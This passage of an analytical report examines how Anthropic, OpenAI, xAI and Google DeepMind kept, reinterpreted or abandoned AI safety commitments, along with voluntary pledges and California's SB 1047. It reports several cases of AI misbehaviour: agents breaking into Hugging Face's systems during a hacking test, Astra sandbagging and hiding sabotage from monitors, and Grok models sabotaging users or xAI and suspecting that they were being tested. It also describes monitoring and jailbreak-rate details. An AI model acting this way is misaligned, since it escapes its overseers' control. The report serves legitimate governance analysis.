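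Version 3.4 of the policy was in force at the time. The duties to delay apply only if Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, or if its competitors do. Anthropic's declaration of 10 November that it had met the AI research threshold rested, as Zinner notes, partly on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. Even if a highly capable model was imminent, the other conditions probably failed:

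- **A clear lead.** Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". That is hard to square with clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model.
- **Safe competitors.** Anthropic would have needed strong evidence that every relevant rival could argue convincingly that catastrophic risk was contained. Amodei did not give this as a reason for the delay.
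- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** This situation never strictly requires a delay.

Anthropic may have had private information about its rivals, so this is not conclusive. But Amodei presented the company's steps as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says they are meant to show that Anthropic believes in principles he wants legislators to adopt, including a slower pace at the frontier. He still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay is consistent with Anthropic's statement, added in April, that it would strongly consider pausing even without a duty to.

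Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continued during the delay, so Anthropic could start in January with better methods. Both assessments can be right, because a delay may reduce a company's lead without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

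The group expected more from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve its successors. It estimated that if Anthropic maintained the wait while AI took over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Anthropic has so far adopted the wait only as an experiment.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. Outsiders can't settle this without the company's original training schedule. Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had also slowed down in 2026, which may have made waiting less of a disadvantage.

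If the delay was genuine, Anthropic did not need strict wording to make it. For two and a half years, its policy seemed to require a pause in training whenever safeguards fell short, but the company announced no comparable pause in that time. It announced this delay nine months after dropping the requirement. The timing does not show that the looser policy caused the restraint, because by November the models were also more capable and Amodei was campaigning for a law. The delay was also short, whereas the pause Karnofsky feared could have lasted years.

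The delay left Anthropic in control of the terms. When Amodei announced it, he gave a purpose and a month, but no test that security or alignment must pass before pretraining begins. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least have asked whether the required safeguards were in place. For ASL-3, they could have compared the company's claims with published requirements, but Anthropic had never finished writing the requirements for higher levels.

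## OpenAI's promise to halt development at the "Critical" level

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it had to act on it. OpenAI still had a similar promise in force on 7 August 2026, when it announced that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached "Critical" for hacking. "Critical" is the highest danger level in OpenAI's policy, which required the company to halt further development at that level. OpenAI slowed development but continued some of the work, and released Astra 27 days later.

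### Scoring a model twice

The first version of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act independently. Each model got one score without its safeguards and another with them. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and to keep developing only those that scored "high" or below.

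To get the second score, testers repeated the same tests on the safeguarded model. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions on a weapons test, but only 3% after OpenAI trains it to refuse. Its risk score falls, but it still has the knowledge, and a single working jailbreak could get it to answer again. The limit was easy to check, but meeting it showed little about whether the safeguards would stop an attacker who kept trying. OpenAI dropped the method in 2025, calling it "flawed".

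For models at the critical level, OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that they would not begin critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told them to. This is much harder to meet because it concerns how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested, including ones where the model has reason to think nobody is watching. OpenAI did not say what evidence would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, argues that the requirement, taken literally, would have been roughly sufficient for safety but difficult to meet, and that OpenAI clearly wasn't taking it seriously.

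The same review accuses OpenAI of ignoring two simpler promises it made in 2023, which were to have independent outsiders audit its scores and to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse. OpenAI could have kept both at the time, so if the accusation is right, a lack of proof cannot explain why it didn't.

### What "sufficiently minimized" requires

OpenAI rewrote the policy in April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat. High models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and Critical models need them during development as well. The new version drops the demand for dependable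 evidence, and OpenAI's list of key changes does not mention the removal.

To meet the new standard, staff list the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm and match each one to safeguards. They choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, then write up the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

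The review objects that none of this sets a level of assurance. It points out that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right response to any dangerous ability, so the phrase "doesn't really say anything".

Some figures for Astra illustrate the complaint. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks when tested without its outer layers of protection. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one would work is

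1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

If an added filter caught 99% of what gets through (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would be less than 1% in ten attempts but about 57% in a thousand. Whether that is "sufficient" depends on how many attempts attackers can make before OpenAI bans them and how much damage one success would do. The framework gives no number for either.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered this criticism directly, but it had made its case when it released the new version. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice and pointed to the new reports on safeguards. This partly answers the criticism. A sensible pass mark for a filter differs from one for a security system, so a single figure in the policy would probably have been a bad one. But the people who choose the pass marks already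 know roughly what their safeguards can do, and they work for a company that wants to release the model.

### Promising only what tests can track

OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids some unprovable promises by setting thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. One criterion is that the risk is "measurable", meaning that testers can build or find a test that closely tracks the potential for harm. Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

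Five others became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. They include nuclear weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely because it believes the problem needs society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, disputes that reasoning, arguing that a need for wider solutions does not "get OpenAI off the hook".

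This is an honest way to avoid an overstrict standard, but it makes the weakest commitments on the dangers that are hardest to measure. Two of the research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, could also spoil the tests in the areas that OpenAI does track. The company's listed possible response to sandbagging is to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

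Even a measurable threshold can be detected late. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the company would have made as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace would produce before this condition could be met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and also gives an earlier one, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist.

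In biology, OpenAI rules out the Critical level using tasks that it considers easier than designing a new pathogen. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four current tests. For example, it scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, where the pass mark was 0.60. As with Anthropic's easy biology tests, a failure is reassuring if testers brought out the model's full ability. But the pass marks are uncertain. OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting the pass marks was difficult.

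### If a rival goes first

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, then judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

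Like Anthropic's remaining duties to pause, the first condition depends on scarce evidence about rivals. The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to its most careless competitor, so if that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the condition with slightly better ones. The review still welcomed the clause, because a company with a legitimate way to lower its standards may have less to lose by admitting that its safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

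### The Critical clause

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three tracked areas, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this condition is easy to meet because OpenAI only has to write the safeguards and controls down. A separate rule requires the safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so a document alone would end the halt but would not satisfy the whole framework.

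OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It had some warning, because it released the first model it treated as High for hacking in February 2026, six months before the announcement about Astra. The framework's 2023 version included a hypothetical case in which staff forecast a critical hacking model six months ahead, and the company stopped training it until safeguards were ready. With Astra, OpenAI reached its conclusion after a few days of test results, the night before it told the public, and it had not published a Critical standard.

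In 2025 OpenAI also changed its definition of Critical hacking, and left that change out of its list too. The 2023 definition required a model either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. Nobody could test the first ability on all software. The new definition replaced "all software projects" with many well-defended critical systems in real use, which testers can at least sample. This made the threshold easier to reach, so the halt would apply sooner.

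### What OpenAI stopped and what it continued

OpenAI wrote in the announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It treated this uncertainty as enough reason to act, as Anthropic had with biological weapons in 2025.

Another incident had disrupted OpenAI's work shortly before, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the company's response to both developments, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) added some details on 1 September. Much of the pause concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward.

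| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some for Astra | Paused it for two weeks |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Held it until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Paused it until staff could move it to a more secure environment; a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting on 18 August |
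| Astra training and testing that met the rules | Continued it |
| Smaller-scale training and tests | Continued them under stricter controls |

OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which before the break-in had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. Now detectors scan a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, even because the evidence is inconclusive, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

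These steps were substantial, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that they may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. But the two-week pause is limited evidence that the Critical clause worked, because OpenAI might have paused even if Astra had tested as harmless. Its August post gave both the break-in and the Astra results as background to the pause. In September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to strengthen its systems.

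### The final decision

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In the same post, it announced that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk for release.

The evidence of danger was strong but incomplete. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, though OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. On a fresh set of 20 flaws, it still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without expert guidance, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in an operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

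OpenAI declared the threshold crossed, even though it could have used Irregular's results to argue that Astra fell short of "many" well-defended systems. By then the declaration had few drawbacks for OpenAI, because it had already built the safeguards and restarted the large training run.

The evidence that Astra was safe to release also had gaps. In one test, OpenAI planted tempting targets around very hard hacking problems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 55% of the time at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that is far too few tasks to rule out a one-in-a-million failure. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests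 does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

Astra had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that models of this kind write out before they answer. When testers gave models an instruction about the style or content of that reasoning, Astra complied 61% of the time in one range of lengths, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught when testers asked it to, and could sometimes hide sabotage from the company's internal monitors. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In a sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that saw both the model's actions and its reasoning caught nearly every attempt.

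OpenAI wrote that it will not accept a further loss of visibility "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it did not publish the limit. Few people would call these tests "dependable evidence" that Astra would never start a major attack on its own. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI's leaders only had to judge the remaining risk low enough.

### The terms of release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September, with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. A small group of testers, which Fortune (2026) described as only a handful of partners, got access to those abilities first. OpenAI planned to extend access to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On a test of writing sample attacks to prove that a flaw is real, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version.

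Ordinary users got a model with several layers of protection. Filters block dangerous answers, accounts that look risky face stricter refusals, and a monitor can pause a conversation when the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. For some requests from software developers, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the model automatically. Four outside teams of testers found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated attacks found new jailbreaks, which the company then worked to block.

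On 22 September OpenAI described two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treats both as High rather than Critical and releases them with the safeguards it designed for GPT-5.6. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, for security work, and Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists both. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a longer account of how it contains, tests and monitors models from training to release.

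As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate Critical standard or a revised framework. The 2025 framework lists controls only for High models. The system card describes many protections beyond that list and summarises an internal report that OpenAI's leaders relied on when they approved the launch. Outsiders can see what the company did but have no published requirements to compare it with.

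### Applied, reinterpreted or superseded?

There is a good case that OpenAI applied the clause. It acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical, and it told the public within a day. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of work most likely to make a model more dangerous. The clause required only that OpenAI specify adequate safeguards, so the company could argue that its new security rules were the missing standard and that any work meeting them could continue.

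But OpenAI did not make that argument in its posts, and the argument conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the words. On 18 August some Astra training was still running, and training a model is developing it. The 2023 version made an exception for work that improves safety, but the 2025 clause does not. OpenAI gave safety work priority in the move to secure environments but did not limit the continuing work to safety. When the story broke, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" as its framework required, but the framework required a halt.

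The case that OpenAI had moved beyond the clause rests on its own account of its plans. On 18 August it wrote that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, which it promised to "evolve". Some of the new rules apply regardless of danger level. For example, the monitoring covers training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the changes as a rewrite. The team named in the original framework may also have changed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but the company disputes this.

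However, the clause still applied when OpenAI approved the release, because OpenAI had promised to revise it but had not yet replaced it. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, in a companion document about new laws in California and Europe. In September, it used the framework's definition to classify Astra as Critical and the framework's test of sufficiency to approve the release.

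OpenAI is best described as having reinterpreted the clause while carrying out part of it. It treated "halt further development" as a requirement to pause only the work that did not meet its new controls. OpenAI published each step, which makes the change much less secretive than "quiet" suggests. But it did not acknowledge that it was doing less than the text required, so the change fits this report's definition of quiet reinterpretation.

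This case only weakly supports the hypothesis about overstrict standards, because proof was not the obstacle. OpenAI could have ended the halt by publishing a standard, and it had at least six months to write one. Cost is a more likely explanation. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue, and a complete halt would have delayed its best product for that market. A literal halt would also have stopped some of the work OpenAI needed to meet the standard, since engineers have to run a model to test its safeguards and often have to train it further to make it safer.

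## Promises that are easy to measure or easy to keep: xAI, Google DeepMind and voluntary pledges

OpenAI put no number on "sufficiently minimized", but in August 2025 xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, issued a framework with two numerical limits. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test and lied less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. Unlike an overstrict standard, the MASK limit was easy for xAI to show a model had met, but it was so lax that meeting it meant little.

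### What MASK measures

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to distinguish honesty from accuracy, which an ordinary quiz cannot do. A model is inaccurate if it gets a fact wrong because it never learned it, and dishonest if it knows the fact but states the opposite.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the procedure. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and record its answer. They then ask about the same fact separately, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes. An answer counts as a lie if the model's belief is consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts it.

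The benchmark has more than 1,500 examples, and *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure they put on a model. Some are requests to invent statistics or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In others, the developer gives the model the facts in private instructions that encourage it to tell the user something else.

The dishonesty rate is a share of all questions, including those on which the model has no consistent belief. Suppose a model has a consistent belief on 80 questions out of 100 and lies on 45 of those 80. Its rate is 45%, so it passes xAI's limit, even though it lied on 56% of the questions on which it had a consistent belief.

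A rate near one half is much easier to measure than a failure rate of one in a million. With 1,500 independent questions, the 95% margin of error for a rate near one half is about 2.5 percentage points.

### What passing would show about loss of control

xAI used MASK as its only numerical limit for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. It reasoned that a tendency to deceive makes such outcomes more likely. This is sensible as far as it goes, since people who supervise an AI rely partly on its own account of what it has done.

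But a model could pass easily and still be dangerous. If it lied only to cover up sabotage, and had reason to do so once in 10,000 tasks, its MASK score could be close to perfect. It could also behave well because it recognised the test, a problem xAI acknowledged in the framework. And a model that answers truthfully might still do harm that nobody thought to ask about.

A bad score is ambiguous too, because a model may lie when its developer's instructions encourage it to. Such a model is untrustworthy, but it is following those instructions, which is nearly the opposite of escaping human control.

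Grok 4 was already on the market when xAI set the limit, and its dishonesty rate on a modified version of MASK was 43%. Grok 4.20, released in 2026, scored 27%. But when developers' instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributed this increase to better instruction-following, which it thought might also explain the lower dishonesty rate.

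xAI ran other tests that bear more directly on loss of control. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into sabotage, Grok 4.20 acted against its user 14% of the time and against xAI 4% of the time, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. It also mentioned in 9% of the audit scenarios that it might be in a test, and xAI noted that it could have had suspicions it did not voice. xAI had set no limit on any of these figures.

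*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August framework, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment" and reports that xAI had not replied. The argument is a little harsh, because honesty matters for supervision, but it's right about the limit, since a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would have passed.

The limit on biology and chemistry questions was more directly related to the harm it was meant to prevent. It was still loose for a weapons safeguard, since someone who asked a model at the limit 20 different restricted questions would get one answer on average. Both limits also had an escape clause, because xAI wrote that the expected benefits of some releases might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

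### The limits disappear

xAI had said that it planned to add more thresholds. When xAI (2025) updated the framework in December to comply with a new California law, it kept both limits and repeated the plan, but added no thresholds.

On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has no numerical limits and does not mention MASK. The company now promises to develop, sell or use a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", with a margin of safety. Unlike the old limits, this promise covers development as well as release, and hacking and manipulation as well as weapons. But xAI decides what is acceptable, and outsiders no longer have a figure to check.

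xAI gave no reason in the new framework for dropping the limits. It took much of its new terminology from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so it may have rewritten the document mainly with regulators in mind.

xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, still measures honesty. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports results on "MASK-Rectified", a version of the MASK test that no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. The correction is reasonable, but these figures can't be compared with the earlier 27%, because the drop may come partly from more honest models and partly from the new scoring.

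xAI's case counts against the idea that promises disappear mainly because nobody can prove they have been kept. xAI could measure its MASK limit and had met it comfortably, yet the limit lasted only ten months, while Anthropic's much more demanding promise to pause lasted more than two years.

### Google DeepMind's aims

Google DeepMind's commitments are harder to check than xAI's original limits. The company published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Each version centres on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections.

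Taken literally, Google DeepMind's website offers a guarantee, while its safety framework promises only best efforts. The website describes the framework as protocols that "ensure" the company's most advanced models remain reliable, thoroughly tested and aligned with human values. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes them as protocols that aim "to address severe risks". The company involves outside parties only "where required or appropriate", so it can decide that they are not needed unless a law says otherwise.

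The firmest commitment is procedural. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind cannot release a model broadly until an internal governance body has approved a written safety case. This makes withholding the model the default, which is stricter than stating an aim. But the company can keep this promise even if the safety case the body approves is weak. Outside reviewers had said that one of its earlier safety cases, on whether a model could scheme, was circular.

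Google DeepMind also qualifies its security commitments. ConductAtlas reports that the company expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the rest of the industry adopts them, and that some of its monitoring tools are still in development.

The framework has covered more risks over time. The first version dealt with autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Version 2.0 added the risk of models deceiving their developers, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The April 2026 version raised one of the security standards and added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, considers it an improvement overall but finds the governance section thin, and concludes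 that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

Google DeepMind's cautious wording did not protect it from accusations of retreat. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published grades for AI companies' safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's reviewers said Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each got a C, Anthropic a C+ and xAI a failing grade. These are the judgments of one panel, assembled by a group that campaigns on AI risk, but they give no sign that companies are less likely to weaken or drop softer promises.

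### Scoring the White House pledges

Studies of many companies offer a broader test of whether companies keep looser promises more often. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored every company on each one. They gave a point only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

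The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which signed last, came last with 13%. The scores on individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Score across the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Label AI-made images and sound (four items) | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws (two items) | 34% |
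| Protect model weights (three items) | 17% |
| Test for every listed type of risk | 13% |
| Share information with government | 13% |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 13% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

(The body of the paper gives 22.9% for protecting weights, but the company scores it describes fit the 17% in the abstract.)

Cost does not explain the whole pattern. Protecting model weights is expensive and scored badly, but companies also have good reason to keep their security methods secret, so some may do more than they publish. Secrecy cannot explain the low score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward works only if people know about it. Labelling scored high partly because half the companies made no image or audio models, and most of those got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

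Vague items did not consistently score worse either. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, and only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their safety teams. But the scorers were deliberately generous on other vague items. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

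Vagueness did make it harder to tell whether a company had kept its word. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, or 24%. They name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. Two careful people can reach opposite conclusions about a promise to "advance privacy" from the same evidence. This makes it hard to show that a company has broken such a promise, even when it has.

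### Seoul and the missing frameworks

The pledges companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They promised to define intolerable risks and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

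Publishing a framework was the easiest of these promises to check and probably the easiest to keep. When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That matches METR's count of 12 published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

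These counts measure only whether a document exists, not how good it is or whether the company follows it. Some signatories may have thought their models were too weak to need one. Still, two in five signatories missed a promise that required no difficult measurement, so a lack of proof cannot be the reason.

A dispute over Grok 4 shows how a company can defend itself when a pledge leaves the details open. xAI released the model in July 2025 without a public safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that in Seoul the company had committed to disclose its models' capabilities and to be transparent about its risk assessments. xAI replied that it had tested the model internally. That may well be true, and it answers a charge of carelessness, but xAI had committed to tell the public. In August the company published its first model card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. It could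 then say that it had disclosed the information late rather than broken its pledge.

### What a high compliance rate hides

Even a perfect score on a pledge does not prove that the pledge achieved anything. Political scientists have debated a similar problem with treaties. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars observed that governments mostly keep their treaties, although few treaties have strong penalties, and concluded that penalties matter little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that governments mostly comply but rejected the conclusion about penalties, because governments choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can keep without much trouble.

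They compare this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still play few wrong notes by switching to easier music.

Downs and colleagues account for difficulty by defining a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, was shallower than it looked because most of the emissions cuts came before governments ratified it.

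The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose ten of them sign two pledges, with these invented results:

| Pledge | Would have done it anyway | Did it after signing | Compliance | Companies that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish what the model can do | 9 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Let outsiders audit security | 0 | 4 | 40% | 4 |

The first pledge looks far more successful when judged by compliance, but the second had four times as much effect on behaviour, despite six broken promises.

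Real pledges seldom show what a company would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues could not determine this, and they recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment. Their results suggest that selection matters. Every company reported what its models could do, which the researchers attribute to market demand for that information. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

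xAI's MASK limit is a rare case where the missing column is partly visible. Grok 4 was on sale with a dishonesty rate of 43%, so a limit of 50% required no change to that model at all. It could still have stopped a later model from getting much worse, but it did not require any to get better.

The White House and Seoul results therefore cannot show whether looser promises are kept more often. An easy promise may have a good record because it requires little, and a vague promise may have one because nobody can agree on what would break it.

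### Can shallow promises become deeper?

Defenders of modest pledges can reply that even a shallow start is useful, because companies get used to testing and reporting, people learn what is practical, and later agreements can require more. Downs and colleagues accept that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

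They object that deeper promises are more tempting to break. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% survives if a country that cheats loses the benefits for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the pattern fits the history of world trade rules. When governments agreed to much lower trade barriers in the 1990s, they also stopped countries that lost a dispute from blocking the ruling.

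Oil tankers are another of their examples. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, where inspectors could rarely watch them. Ships discharged several times the legal limit, and in some cases 30 times the legal limit. From 1978 a new agreement instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers then complied. The new rule was both easier to check and more expensive to break, so the example does not show which change mattered more.

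The AI pledges became deeper on paper between 2023 and 2024, going from testing and reporting to a promise not to release models with intolerable risks, but companies faced no penalty for breaking either set. If Downs and colleagues are right, broken promises should have become more common. The missing Seoul frameworks fit that prediction only loosely, because different companies signed the two sets of pledges and different researchers judged them.

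## From "reasonable assurance" to published plans: AI laws in the United States and Europe

The companies that signed the White House and Seoul pledges faced no fine for breaking them. In 2024 California's legislature tried to introduce penalties through SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Early drafts required "reasonable assurance" that a developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. The governor vetoed a weaker version, and the American laws that followed require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it.

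### SB 1047 in June 2024

The bill mainly covered models trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill for a hearing that June. The bill would require developers to write a safety protocol before training a model. The protocol would have to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" of this. A separate clause would ban commercial or public use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2028, each developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor.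 Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations.

Under this wording, the assurance had only to be reasonable and the risk did not have to be zero. As Brookings points out, the bill also stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". It did not specify how much doubt developers could leave. US nuclear regulators use the same phrase without a fixed probability, but they can draw on decades of reactor licensing to interpret it.

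### Did opponents misread it?

Some opponents claimed that developers would have to "prove" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". Brookings agrees, but replies that the bill never required it.

The threat of prosecution made the standard sound stricter than it was. The bill required developers to submit their safety documents under penalty of perjury, and the startup investor Y Combinator suggested that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. In California, perjury means wilfully stating something you know to be untrue, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would not be perjury. Still, a company lawyer who saw both "assurance" and "perjury" in the bill would probably want a great deal of evidence before anyone signed.

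A fairer objection was that a developer had to name tests that would be good enough for a model it had not yet trained, when researchers could not agree which tests show that a finished model could help someone build a weapon. An auditor would have faced the same difficulty in 2028. The bill required enough evidence rather than certainty, but there was no accepted way to decide how much was enough.

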